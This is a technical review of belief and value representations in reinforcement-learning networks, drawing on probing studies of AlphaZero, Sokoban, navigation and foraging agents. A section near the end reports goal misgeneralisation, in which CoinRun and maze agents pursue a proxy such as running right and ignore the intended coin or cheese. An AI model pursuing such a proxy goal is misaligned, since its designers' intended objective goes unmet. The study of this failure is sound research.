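Suppose the tank has an inlet pump that is either running or stopped, and that switches with probability 0.1 between steps. A flow sensor gives a signal 80 per cent of the time when the pump is running and 20 per cent of the time when it is stopped. If both states are equally likely at first, a signal raises the probability of "running" to 0.80. Before the next reading the pump may have switched, so this falls to $0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.20=0.74$. If the sensor then stays silent, the probability becomes

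$$\frac{0.2\times0.74}{0.2\times0.74+0.8\times0.26}\approx0.42.$$

Silence followed by a signal gives 0.58 instead. The later reading counts for more because the pump may have switched since the earlier one. A network that only counted signals could not tell these two histories apart.

An agent needs to remember only its belief to act optimally. If two histories lead to the same belief, each action has the same expected reward after either history and the same chance of producing each next observation. Given the same action and observation, the update rule then produces the same next belief, so the same holds at every later step. The optimal action values therefore depend on the history only through the belief.

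A belief can contain far more than a task needs. In a decision process with a partly hidden state (a POMDP), a belief over $K$ states has $K-1$ free numbers, as *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) notes. If the agent's actions do not affect the environment, the value is a weighted sum, $V=\sum_s b(s)V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. This sum determines the belief when there are two states with different values, but with 25 states, many different beliefs have the same value. A full belief also covers variables that never affect the reward. Exact beliefs take too much computation in practice, so deep reinforcement learning normally relies on a learned summary of the history, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. How much of the belief that summary includes depends on training.

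### From graded evidence to a choice

In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) studied networks that gather noisy evidence before they choose. In each trial, the network receives two stimuli and a cue indicating which one is relevant. Each stimulus has a *coherence*, the difference between its two input channels. The sign of the relevant coherence determines the right choice, and its size determines how easy the sign is to distinguish from the noise. After the stimuli end, there is a delay before the network chooses. The relevant coherence corresponds to the tank's level, with a threshold at zero.

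Kononov and colleagues trained recurrent networks of the same 250-unit design on this task, some with PPO and others with supervised learning. They stopped training each network when it reached 95 per cent accuracy. In the PPO networks, activity during the stimulus moved to a point on a continuous surface, and the position of that point depended on both coherences. The activity kept its state through the delay, then settled at one of two *fixed points*, one for each choice, where it no longer changed from step to step.

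These networks therefore held a graded quantity first and only afterwards just the side of the boundary it fell on. A graded memory is necessary while noisy evidence is still arriving, as the example with two gauge readings showed. In these networks it lasted into the delay, with activity remaining on the surface after the stimuli had ended, even though one bit would have been enough by then. The surface also encoded the coherence of the irrelevant stimulus. Partway through training, the surface began to stretch along the relevant coherence before the two fixed points had fully separated.

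The evidence for the surface is mostly visual. To draw it, Kononov and colleagues compressed the activity into three numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a shorter code. They added a training term that made the first two numbers correlate with the two coherences. The term can succeed only if the activity contains information about the coherences, but it also encourages the arrangement that the plots show. They give no read-out score for trials in which the coherence has the same sign. Such a score would directly test whether the networks represented more about the coherence than its sign.

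Kononov and colleagues show the surface only for the PPO networks, so it also can't be used to distinguish the effects of reward training from those of supervised training. They compare the two methods by where activity settles if the stimulus stays on for a long time. The supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point. The PPO networks often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when coherence was low, and did so more often when their initial weights covered a wider range.

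A fixed point of this kind can still be graded. While the same units remain active, the network's update is linear, $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the constant input from the stimulus. The activity therefore settles at

$$\mathbf{h}^*=(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{W})^{-1}\mathbf{s},$$

which shifts smoothly as the coherence changes. The supervised networks may thus have had a continuous surface of their own, made of fixed points.

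The two groups differed in more than their learning rule. The supervised networks received a target at every step, which was to withhold the choice until the last step. The PPO networks learned from the actions they sampled, and their training loss included an error in predicted reward. Kononov and colleagues also found that the settling patterns kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, so two networks that stopped at the same accuracy may have been at different stages. They describe large ensembles but give the number of networks only in a supplementary chart. They do not state the reward values, so we can't treat the experiment as a test of binary reward in particular.

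### Networks that learn only to predict value

A cleaner test of what value alone can teach comes from Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. Their networks took no actions and had a single output, the predicted value $\hat V_t$. They learned by temporal-difference learning, which reduces the error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t.$$

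This is the gap between the current prediction and a slightly better-informed one made a step later.

The tasks copy experiments on mice. Each trial starts with an odour, a reward of 1 follows between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, and a gap of variable length separates the reward from the next odour. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is omitted in 10 per cent of trials, and nothing marks the omission. The model of the task has 25 hidden states, 14 for the time since the odour while a reward is due and 11 for the time spent in the gap.

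Each reward in these tasks is either 0 or 1, but the value varies smoothly because it depends on how soon a reward is likely to come and whether one will come at all. Just after an odour in Task 2, the probability that a reward will come is 0.90. If it has not come by the time half of all rewards would have arrived, the probability falls to about $0.45/(0.45+0.10)=0.82$. After the last possible reward time, the probability is zero.

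Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 gated units on each task, then fitted a linear read-out of the full 25-number belief and scored it on new trials. The share of the beliefs' variance that it explained rose from 0.38 before training to 0.61 after in Task 1, and from 0.41 to 0.67 in Task 2. A linear read-out of the true hidden state also improved, and came close to the best score that the observations allow. These read-outs recovered much more than the one number per step that the networks were trained to output.

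But the networks did not need to represent the belief in this form to predict value. When Hennig and colleagues varied network size from 2 to 100 units on Task 2, networks with only two units learned the value accurately. Linear read-outs of the belief and the true state were much worse for these small networks than for the large ones.

Part of that failure comes from the probe. A linear read-out of two units can produce only beliefs that lie on a plane, while the true beliefs spread through many more dimensions. But the belief in these tasks depends only on which event came last and how long ago, because an odour can arrive only at the end of a gap and a reward always starts a new one. Two units could in principle encode both facts, and a nonlinear read-out could then recover the whole belief. The low scores therefore show only that the belief was hard to read from the two-unit networks.

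The untrained networks' scores also need careful interpretation, because they were already substantial, at 0.38 and 0.41, and rose with the number of units. Past events leave traces in an untrained recurrent network that roughly indicate how much time has passed, and the belief depends only on the last event and the time since it. Hennig and colleagues also froze the recurrent weights at carefully scaled random values and trained only the output. For some scales, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and linear read-outs recovered both the beliefs and the hidden states.

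Trained networks did differ from untrained ones in how their activity changed over time. If nothing further happens, the belief returns to its resting value, certainty of being in the gap, just after 14 steps of 0.2 seconds following an odour in Task 2, and about 10 steps after a reward. Hennig and colleagues measured how long each network took to return to its own resting pattern. In every trained network, activity lasted longer after an odour than after a reward, and no untrained network showed this difference. In the best of the networks with frozen random weights, activity took around 200 steps to settle after either event. Among the trained networks, activity after an odour lasted longer in every Task 1 network than in any Task 2 network, as we would expect if only the Task 2 networks had to allow for a missing reward.

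This test shows that training adapted the network to the task, but it does not distinguish a belief from a summary that is only good enough to estimate value. The value also returns to its resting level once a reward is no longer possible. The two-unit networks also passed the test, although their beliefs were hard to read.

In another task, the reward stayed at either 1 or 10 for five trials in a row, and the network had to infer the current size from earlier rewards. The trained networks again predicted value well. Hennig and colleagues examined one network closely and found that its activity followed a separate path for each reward size. This separation lasted through the gaps between trials and faded only when the gaps were longer than those in training.

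### Relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief

Hennig's networks had no policy, and nearly everything in their beliefs mattered for future reward. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents that act, and added variables irrelevant to the reward. Their agents learned action values with a recurrent form of DQN. The experiments covered five types of recurrent unit, with 32 units per recurrent layer and four training runs per type.

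In the first environment, the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor and a treasure lies to one side of the far end. Only the first observation indicates which side. The agent receives a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall. In a harder version, the agent moves in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. In the second environment, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a map towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, so it is never positive. In a variant, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing.

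During training, Lambrechts and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the true belief. This estimate rose with the return, the total discounted reward. The table gives the correlation between mutual information and return across all unit types and training stages.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
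| T-Maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The return and the memory's information about the belief both tend to rise during training, so these correlations do not show that a better belief caused a better return. Comparing types of recurrent unit is a little more informative. The LSTM struggled to reach a high return in the T-Mazes, and its memory also held less information about the belief.

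In the corridor of 50 without random moves, the belief is always certain, and an optimal agent visits 102 states equally often, 51 positions in each of two mazes. The memory can therefore hold at most $\log_2 102\approx6.67$ bits about the belief, and the best networks reached an estimated 6.5. Of the 6.67 bits, one gives the side of the treasure and the other 5.67 give the position. The agent needs to remember only the side to choose well, because it can walk until it observes the junction and then turn. Yet no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

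The learning algorithm explains the difference. A network that learns action values has to predict how much the treasure is worth from each position. With a discount factor of 0.98, that value rises from about 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction. Each position has a different value, so the network must track its position even though its choice of action does not depend on position. The 5 bits are therefore evidence about what value learning produces. An agent that learned its policy directly, with no value estimate, might need far fewer.

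Lambrechts and colleagues then gave the agent noisy readings of one or four extra variables that drifted at random and never affected the reward. During training, the agent's memory gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the extra variables. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four extra variables in the T-Maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant state, since four drifting numbers contain a lot of information to begin with. In the T-Maze, one type of unit, the BRC, did not lose information about the extra variables, and with four of them it also failed to learn the task.

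These figures come from a neural estimator that gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a decrease may mean that the extra variables became harder to extract rather than that the network had erased them. The relevant information also rose when Lambrechts and colleagues measured it on histories from partly or fully random actions, so the rise was not limited to the agent's usual behaviour, though the information was lower when the actions were more random.

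### Histories that an optimal agent would merge

In a simple bandit task, the hidden state is a set of unknown probabilities rather than a place, as it is in the T-Maze. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability that is fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. The agent's belief depends only on the number of successes and failures for each lever. An estimate of each lever's probability is not enough to choose well. If all probabilities were equally likely at first, an untried lever and one with five successes in ten pulls both have an expected reward of 0.5, but the untried lever is the better choice early in the episode because the agent has more to learn from it.

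In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks. They used reward to train networks on four bandit tasks, two of this kind and two with normally distributed payouts, and a supervised loss for ten prediction tasks. Each 20-step episode had its own unknown odds or averages, which the network had to learn anew, so training across many episodes was a form of *meta-learning*. The optimal solution is known for all 14 tasks, and the trained networks performed almost identically to it.

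Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states using a test from computer science for whether one machine *simulates* another. They fitted a small network that converts the trained network's state into the optimal agent's record of the episode, such as its counts of successes and failures. The optimal agent nearly always produced the same output from that record as the trained network did. The researchers also fitted a conversion in the other direction and ran the trained network's output layer on the converted state, but those outputs did not always match the optimal agent's.

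The likely reason is that the trained networks kept distinctions that an optimal agent discards. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts and so the same belief. A trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case no function of the counts can give both states. Mikulik and colleagues point out that nothing in training rewards the network for merging the two states. Some of the mismatch could also come from the test itself, because the conversion filled in only the few directions in which the network's activity varied most and set the rest to their averages.

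Untrained networks again complicated the comparison. On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often convert an untrained network's state into the optimal agent's record about as accurately as a trained network's state. A large random network tends to reach a different state after each history, so its state contains the same record in a less compact form. But the untrained networks' outputs did not resemble the optimal agent's.

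### Value targets and spare capacity

Hennig's networks kept more of the belief than they needed, while those of Lambrechts and colleagues lost information about some of it. The requirements of a value target can explain both results. The network outputs one number at a time, but that number has to be right after every sequence of observations that might follow, so the network must distinguish any two histories that lead to different values later on. In Hennig's tasks, it must therefore track both the last event and the time since it happened, which together determine the whole belief. The drifting variables in the T-Maze don't affect any later value, so training on the target does not favor keeping them.

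Beyond that minimum, the target does not determine what the network represents or in what format, so the size of the network matters. A small network can meet the minimum with a compact code that a linear probe decodes poorly, while a large one can spread the same information over many units, where a weighted sum can pick out each state. But larger untrained networks were also easier to decode than smaller ones. Compared with untrained networks of the same size, Hennig's 50-unit networks showed a gain of 0.23 in Task 1 and 0.26 in Task 2.

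Researchers also have a practical reason to use more units than the task requires. Mikulik and colleagues found that layers of three units would be enough in principle for their prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and gave noisier results. They used 32 units for prediction and 256 for the bandits. Too little memory, however, rules out the optimal solution. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply, and on some tasks it stayed below the recurrent network's even with a longer window.

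Spare capacity allows a network to represent a fuller belief but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied the simulation test to meta-trained agents on a range of partially observable tasks. Agents that also learned to predict future observations had states closer to the optimal beliefs than conventional agents did.

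A closer match to the belief does not always help, however. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes agents that receive an estimate of the belief as a weighted set of possible states. The experiments compared several ways of encoding that set on eight tasks, using the same learning algorithm and policy network throughout. Encodings from which the belief could be reconstructed accurately were not necessarily good inputs for control. Pretraining the encoder on a task-specific target greatly improved performance when the target captured what the decision depended on. It could hurt performance when the target left out uncertainty, because an agent that cannot represent its uncertainty has no basis for deciding when to gather more information.

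## What game-playing and navigation agents encode

For the small networks of the last two sections, researchers could compute the ideal representation and compare activations with it. Nobody can do this for an agent that plays chess or finds its way through a house, so researchers choose variables that seem useful and test whether these can be decoded from the activations. Most of these agents also learned from much richer signals than one bit per episode. Of the agents described here, only those trained on the game CoinRun and a related set of mazes had a reward with two values, and the evidence about them comes mainly from their behaviour.

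### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, learns chess by playing against itself. Its network receives the position of every piece and passes the board through 20 blocks of layers. A value head uses the last block's output to predict the outcome of the game, and a policy head uses it to give a probability for each move. To choose a move, the system runs 800 simulations of possible continuations, guided by the outputs of both heads.

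The value head learns from the result of the game, which is a win, a draw or a loss. This signal is sparse and nearly binary. The policy head has a much denser target, because it learns to match the probability $\pi_a$ that the search assigned to each move $a$. Its loss for a position is

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the network's own probability for the move. Both losses shape the same 20 blocks.

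*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed these blocks for a wide range of chess concepts. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by combining terms for material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, mobility and other features. The researchers used positions from human games, so the test data stayed the same while AlphaZero's play changed. They fitted a linear probe for each concept at every block and at many points in training, typically on 100,000 positions, and scored it on 30,000 others. A penalty on the weights forced each probe to rely on a small fraction of the block's 16,384 activations.

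Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth block explained more than 75 per cent of the variance, and accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

The results for material are harder to interpret. Each player's piece count could be recovered with a probe from every block, and even from the input, throughout training. The difference between the two counts became recoverable only after training, and more so in deeper blocks. But the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so this information must have been linearly available from the start. Training probably concentrated it in fewer activations, so that it could be recovered with a probe that had few weights.

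Probe accuracy for threats and for Stockfish's measure of material imbalance peaked in an early block of well-trained networks and then fell sharply. The later blocks may have discarded these intermediate results after using them, or encoded them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

To relate the concepts to the value head, McGrath and colleagues predicted its output $v$ from the differences in piece counts,

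$$\hat v=\tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}+b),$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ lists the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the values that chess books give for the pieces. In a second model built from six Stockfish concepts, material began to predict the output at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered only from 32,000 steps onwards. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games from different stages of training before he saw these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and the version at 32,000 steps a solid one.

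These findings do not distinguish a representation of the position from a representation of its value. Stockfish's score is an estimate of who is winning, so a probe could predict it well from AlphaZero's own estimate. The probe's largest errors are consistent with this. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's scoring function can omit such captures because its search can find them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them. In these positions, the probe's predictions were closer to the likely result of the game than Stockfish's scores were, even though the probe was fitted to Stockfish's scores.

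The policy head's target also means that the probes' findings can't be credited to game results alone. The target comes from a search that plays moves forward under the rules of chess, so its probabilities contain information about each move's consequences. If a move lets the opponent checkmate immediately, for example, the search will give it a low probability, and the network learns this without waiting for the game to end. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this target taught the network to look at least one move ahead, because probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They studied only networks trained on both targets, so we can't tell which concepts would have formed from results alone. The results themselves depended partly on the network, since in 80 per cent of its games the system could resign when its own value estimate became low enough.

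### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Chess positions are fully visible, so the probes tested what AlphaZero computes from the board, not what it remembers. Positions are also fully visible in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent agent that had no built-in search or model of the game. Its network had three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid, and updated these activations three times before each move. The agent received 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off, 10 for completing the puzzle and −0.01 at every step. Its value head learned from the same rewards. After training,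 the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles.

For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either variable could also be "never". The labels came from the agent's later actions in the episode.

"Never" is by far the most common label, so Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The F1 score for a class combines the probe's false alarms and misses. The table averages their published class scores for the middle layer.

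| Variable | One square: activations | One square: raw board | 3×3 squares: activations | 3×3 squares: raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box's push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the probes on activations, so the network stores most of the plan for a square at that square. However, the comparison with the raw board exaggerates how much the network learned. A probe on one square of the board receives only what is on that square, while the network's connections bring information from the rest of the board to each position, as they would even in an untrained network. Bush and colleagues also fitted probes after every million steps of early training, and the scores rose as the agent improved, which is stronger evidence of learning. Some of that rise could reflect more predictable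 behaviour, since the labels depended on what the agent did at each stage.

This agent represents moves that it will make much later, whereas an abstraction that preserves only the optimal action would keep just the next move. The agent probably needs the later moves to find the next one. To tell whether a push is safe, the network has to work out where the boxes will go afterwards. The theory of abstraction does not cover such intermediate results.

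The plans also improved with more computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour increasingly well. Bush and colleagues cite earlier findings by Guez and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues that agents of this type solve more puzzles when forced to wait. This benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the plans became decodable.

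To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They then edited the activations, adding the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

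| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of directions. Some random directions therefore diverted the agent often, but the probe's directions diverted it much more reliably.

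Edits could also help the agent. In another set of puzzles, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocked the way to a second box. The agent solved none of these puzzles unless it could wait before moving. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that the agent would enter the corridor, it solved puzzles that it otherwise failed, because the edit supplied part of a plan that the network had not had time to compute.

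Among results from larger agents, these are the clearest evidence that a network uses the information a probe can read from it. But the Sokoban agents were rewarded for individual boxes, so it is unknown whether agents rewarded only for completing the puzzle would form the same plans.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Chess and Sokoban agents are given the whole board, but the agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) had to discover their surroundings. Each agent had no camera or touch sensor and had to reach a given point in a simulated house it had never visited. At every step it received the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action and a signal that it was close to the goal. Since the agent's position is an input, decoding it from the activations would show little.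 The walls are not an input, and the agent can detect them only when it tries to move and fails.

The reward was dense. If $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal, the reward for each movement was

$$r_t=(d_t-d_{t+1})-0.001.$$

The agent received a further 2.5 for stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal. Because $d_t$ is measured around the walls, the reward at each training step gave the agent information about how the layout of the house affected its route. If the goal is 3 metres away behind a wall and the route around the wall is 12 metres long, a step towards the wall can bring the agent closer to the goal in a straight line but lengthen its route, which earns a negative reward. The agent received no reward in the test houses, so any information about their walls had to come from its own movements.

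The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also varied how many recent observations an agent could remember. The agent almost always failed with only the current observation, and its performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps.

A linear probe of the agent's memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was 96 per cent accurate. Wijmans and colleagues compare these figures with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but that baseline is too low if collisions are much rarer or more common than steps without one.

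They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for an untrained network moved along the same paths. The decoder was a nonlinear network and had learned what houses usually look like. If the agent had followed one wall, for example, the decoder often drew another parallel to it. Part of each map therefore came from the decoder, but the difference in scores between trained and untrained agents must come from their memories.

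In another test, a second agent started with the first agent's final memory and made the same journey. Wijmans and colleagues measured path efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counting as zero. The first agents averaged 62.9 per cent and the second agents 85.0 per cent, as they cut out detours and took shortcuts. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored 13 points lower, so the trained agent's memory accounts for 13 of the 22 points gained. Some of the rest arises because the researchers left out journeys that the first agent had failed, which alone would raise the first agents' average to about 66 per cent.

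The second agents had learned to use such memories during their own training. Their success shows that the memory contains usable information about the house, but it doesn't show that the first agent uses a map while navigating.

The agents' memories were also selective. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded earlier positions from them, the decoders did worse on positions visited during a detour that looped back on itself. An agent that has left a dead end no longer benefits from remembering where it was. Lambrechts and colleagues similarly found that their agents' memories lost information about variables that did not affect the reward.

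The agents' memories also depended on what they could observe. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera, and suggest that sight allowed simpler strategies. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths and failed in every new house. That agent had the same architecture and reward as the others, so the reward alone did not determine whether an agent developed a general method of mapping.

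### Satiety in foraging agents

The quantity most like the tank's level is the satiety of the agents in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024). These agents moved through a simulated field, eating food and avoiding poison. Each agent's satiety ranged from 0 to 100, fell at a constant rate, and changed by between −25 and 50 with each item eaten. An agent died when its satiety reached 0. The reward at every frame was the current satiety, so the reward signal was dense and graded.

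With such a reward, the value of a situation depends directly on the quantity. If satiety is $s$ and falls by $k$ per frame, and we ignore food and death, the value is

$$V=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n(s-kn)=\frac{s}{1-\gamma}-\frac{k\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The value therefore rises linearly with satiety. A network has to track satiety at all levels to predict value accurately, whereas a controller rewarded for being on the right side of a threshold does not.

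Sokoloski and colleagues compared feedforward and recurrent agents, with and without satiety as an input. They used satiety to predict each agent's value estimate $\hat V$ over 100,000 frames, rather than decoding satiety from the activations. Satiety predicted the estimate well in agents that received it as an input and in recurrent agents without that input, which had to infer it from what they had eaten. It did not predict the estimate well in feedforward agents without the input, which had no way to infer it.

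These regressions predict $\hat V$ from quantities such as satiety, whereas a probe would predict those quantities from the network's activations. They still give a lower bound on how well a linear probe would do. If satiety alone explains some share of the variance in $\hat V$, then $\hat V$ explains the same share of the variance in satiety, because the squared correlation is the same in both directions. Since $\hat V$ in these agents is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, the best linear probe for satiety on that layer must explain at least that share on the same data.

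Sokoloski and colleagues then added a second variable, the time until the agent next ate. Together, the two variables explained about three quarters of the variance in the value estimates of feedforward agents with a satiety input, and more when photographs represented the food. They explained only a moderate share in recurrent agents. The researchers conclude that the recurrent agents also tracked other relevant variables, but do not identify those variables.

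The agents' eating habits show that information in the value estimate need not guide the policy in an obvious way. Satiety could not exceed 100, so eating when nearly full wasted food. Agents with a satiety input often paused in front of food until they were hungrier. Recurrent agents without this input had value estimates that tracked satiety, yet they wasted more food than the corresponding feedforward agents. The policy and the value estimate were computed from the same layer, so the information was available to the policy too. The policy may not have learned to use this information for timing meals, or the inferred satiety may have been too inaccurate to help.

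### When another feature takes the quantity's place

In the foraging task, the reward changed whenever satiety did. The reward in CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, provides much less information. The player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is for collecting the coin, which ends the level.

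In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on many levels of a video game, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random in new levels, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

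The coin's position determined the reward, but an agent could earn every reward in training without using it, because moving right always led to the coin. In Suau's corridor, the agent could likewise ignore whether it had the key, because its position implied that it did.

Agents sometimes run into a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues set a baseline for success on the new levels by making the coin invisible and measuring how often the agent would have touched it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with agents trained on 100,000 levels. A standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against a baseline of 55.50 per cent. The paper attributes the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards, since the agent still ran past coins.

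Small changes to the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The reward was still sparse and binary, but moving right no longer guaranteed it.

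The results were less encouraging in a similar maze experiment, where agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner stopped being a perfect strategy at much smaller sizes.

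The misled CoinRun network's behaviour cannot show whether it represents the coin. The coin is visible on the screen, so at least the early layers receive information about it. Later layers might discard this information, or they might keep it without using it to choose actions. In both cases the agent would run past the coin. The improvement with 2 per cent random levels doesn't settle the question either, because those agents were trained differently from the start. It shows only what a network can learn when the coin's position matters.

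Behaviour is more informative when it does depend on the coin. If moving only the coin reliably changes the agent's route, every layer on the way to the output must carry some information about the coin's position.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour which feature has replaced the coin. An agent that runs right might be following a direction or heading for the tall wall that the coin always stood beside in training. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the direction, but they also report that the part of the network that estimates value had learned a location instead. An agent's policy and value estimate can therefore rely on different substitutes for the same quantity, and its movements reveal only the one that the policy uses.

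Researchers could fit a probe for the coin's position to the misled agent's last hidden layer, using levels with randomly placed coins. This could help to show whether the network no longer encodes the position or encodes it without using it. If the position were still readable, retraining only the final layer on such levels would test whether the encoding was accurate enough to guide the agent to the coin.

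## Auxiliary losses

Langosco and colleagues got agents to pursue the coin in CoinRun by changing the training levels. A designer can also leave the task unchanged and add an *auxiliary loss* that trains the network to predict something else, such as the next observation. The network can then learn quantities that it would not yet learn from reward alone. But representing more quantities does not always increase reward, and some auxiliary losses increase reward without adding any information about the environment.

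### One trunk, several losses

The agent's network has a shared part, the *trunk*, which feeds the policy head, usually a value head, and an auxiliary head that predicts the extra target. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses, so the trunk's weights $\theta$ receive a weighted sum of the gradients:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}.$$

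After training, the designer can remove the auxiliary head without changing the agent's actions. An auxiliary loss also leaves the rewards unchanged, so it cannot change which policy is best, unlike some ways of making rewards denser.

Suppose the tank has an exact gauge and a level that drifts by up to 10 cm between decisions. Suppose also that the network represents only which side of the 50 cm threshold the level is on, and already chooses the right action almost every time. The reward gradient is then close to zero at every level. An auxiliary head could be added and trained by squared error to predict the next reading. Away from the ends of the tank, the best prediction is the current level. If all drifts are equally likely, the drift alone gives this prediction an average squared error of 33 cm². If the network represents only the side, the best prediction is 25 or 75 cm, which adds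 $50^2/12\approx208$ cm² to the error.

This network's prediction is about 20 cm too low at 95 cm and about 20 cm too high at 55 cm. The auxiliary gradient therefore pushes the activations for the two levels apart, even though the valve should open at both. The same happens below the threshold. A linear head can minimize its error only if a weighted sum of the trunk's activations gives the level. A linear probe on that layer would then succeed because the loss had trained the network to make the level readable.

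The loss also trains the network to distinguish inputs with the same $p$, such as 55 on the fine gauge and 65 on the coarse one, because their expected next readings differ. But if the level were redrawn at random before every reading, the best prediction would always be 50 cm, and the network would learn nothing about the level from the loss. Allchin's agents similarly gained nothing from predicting random symbols.

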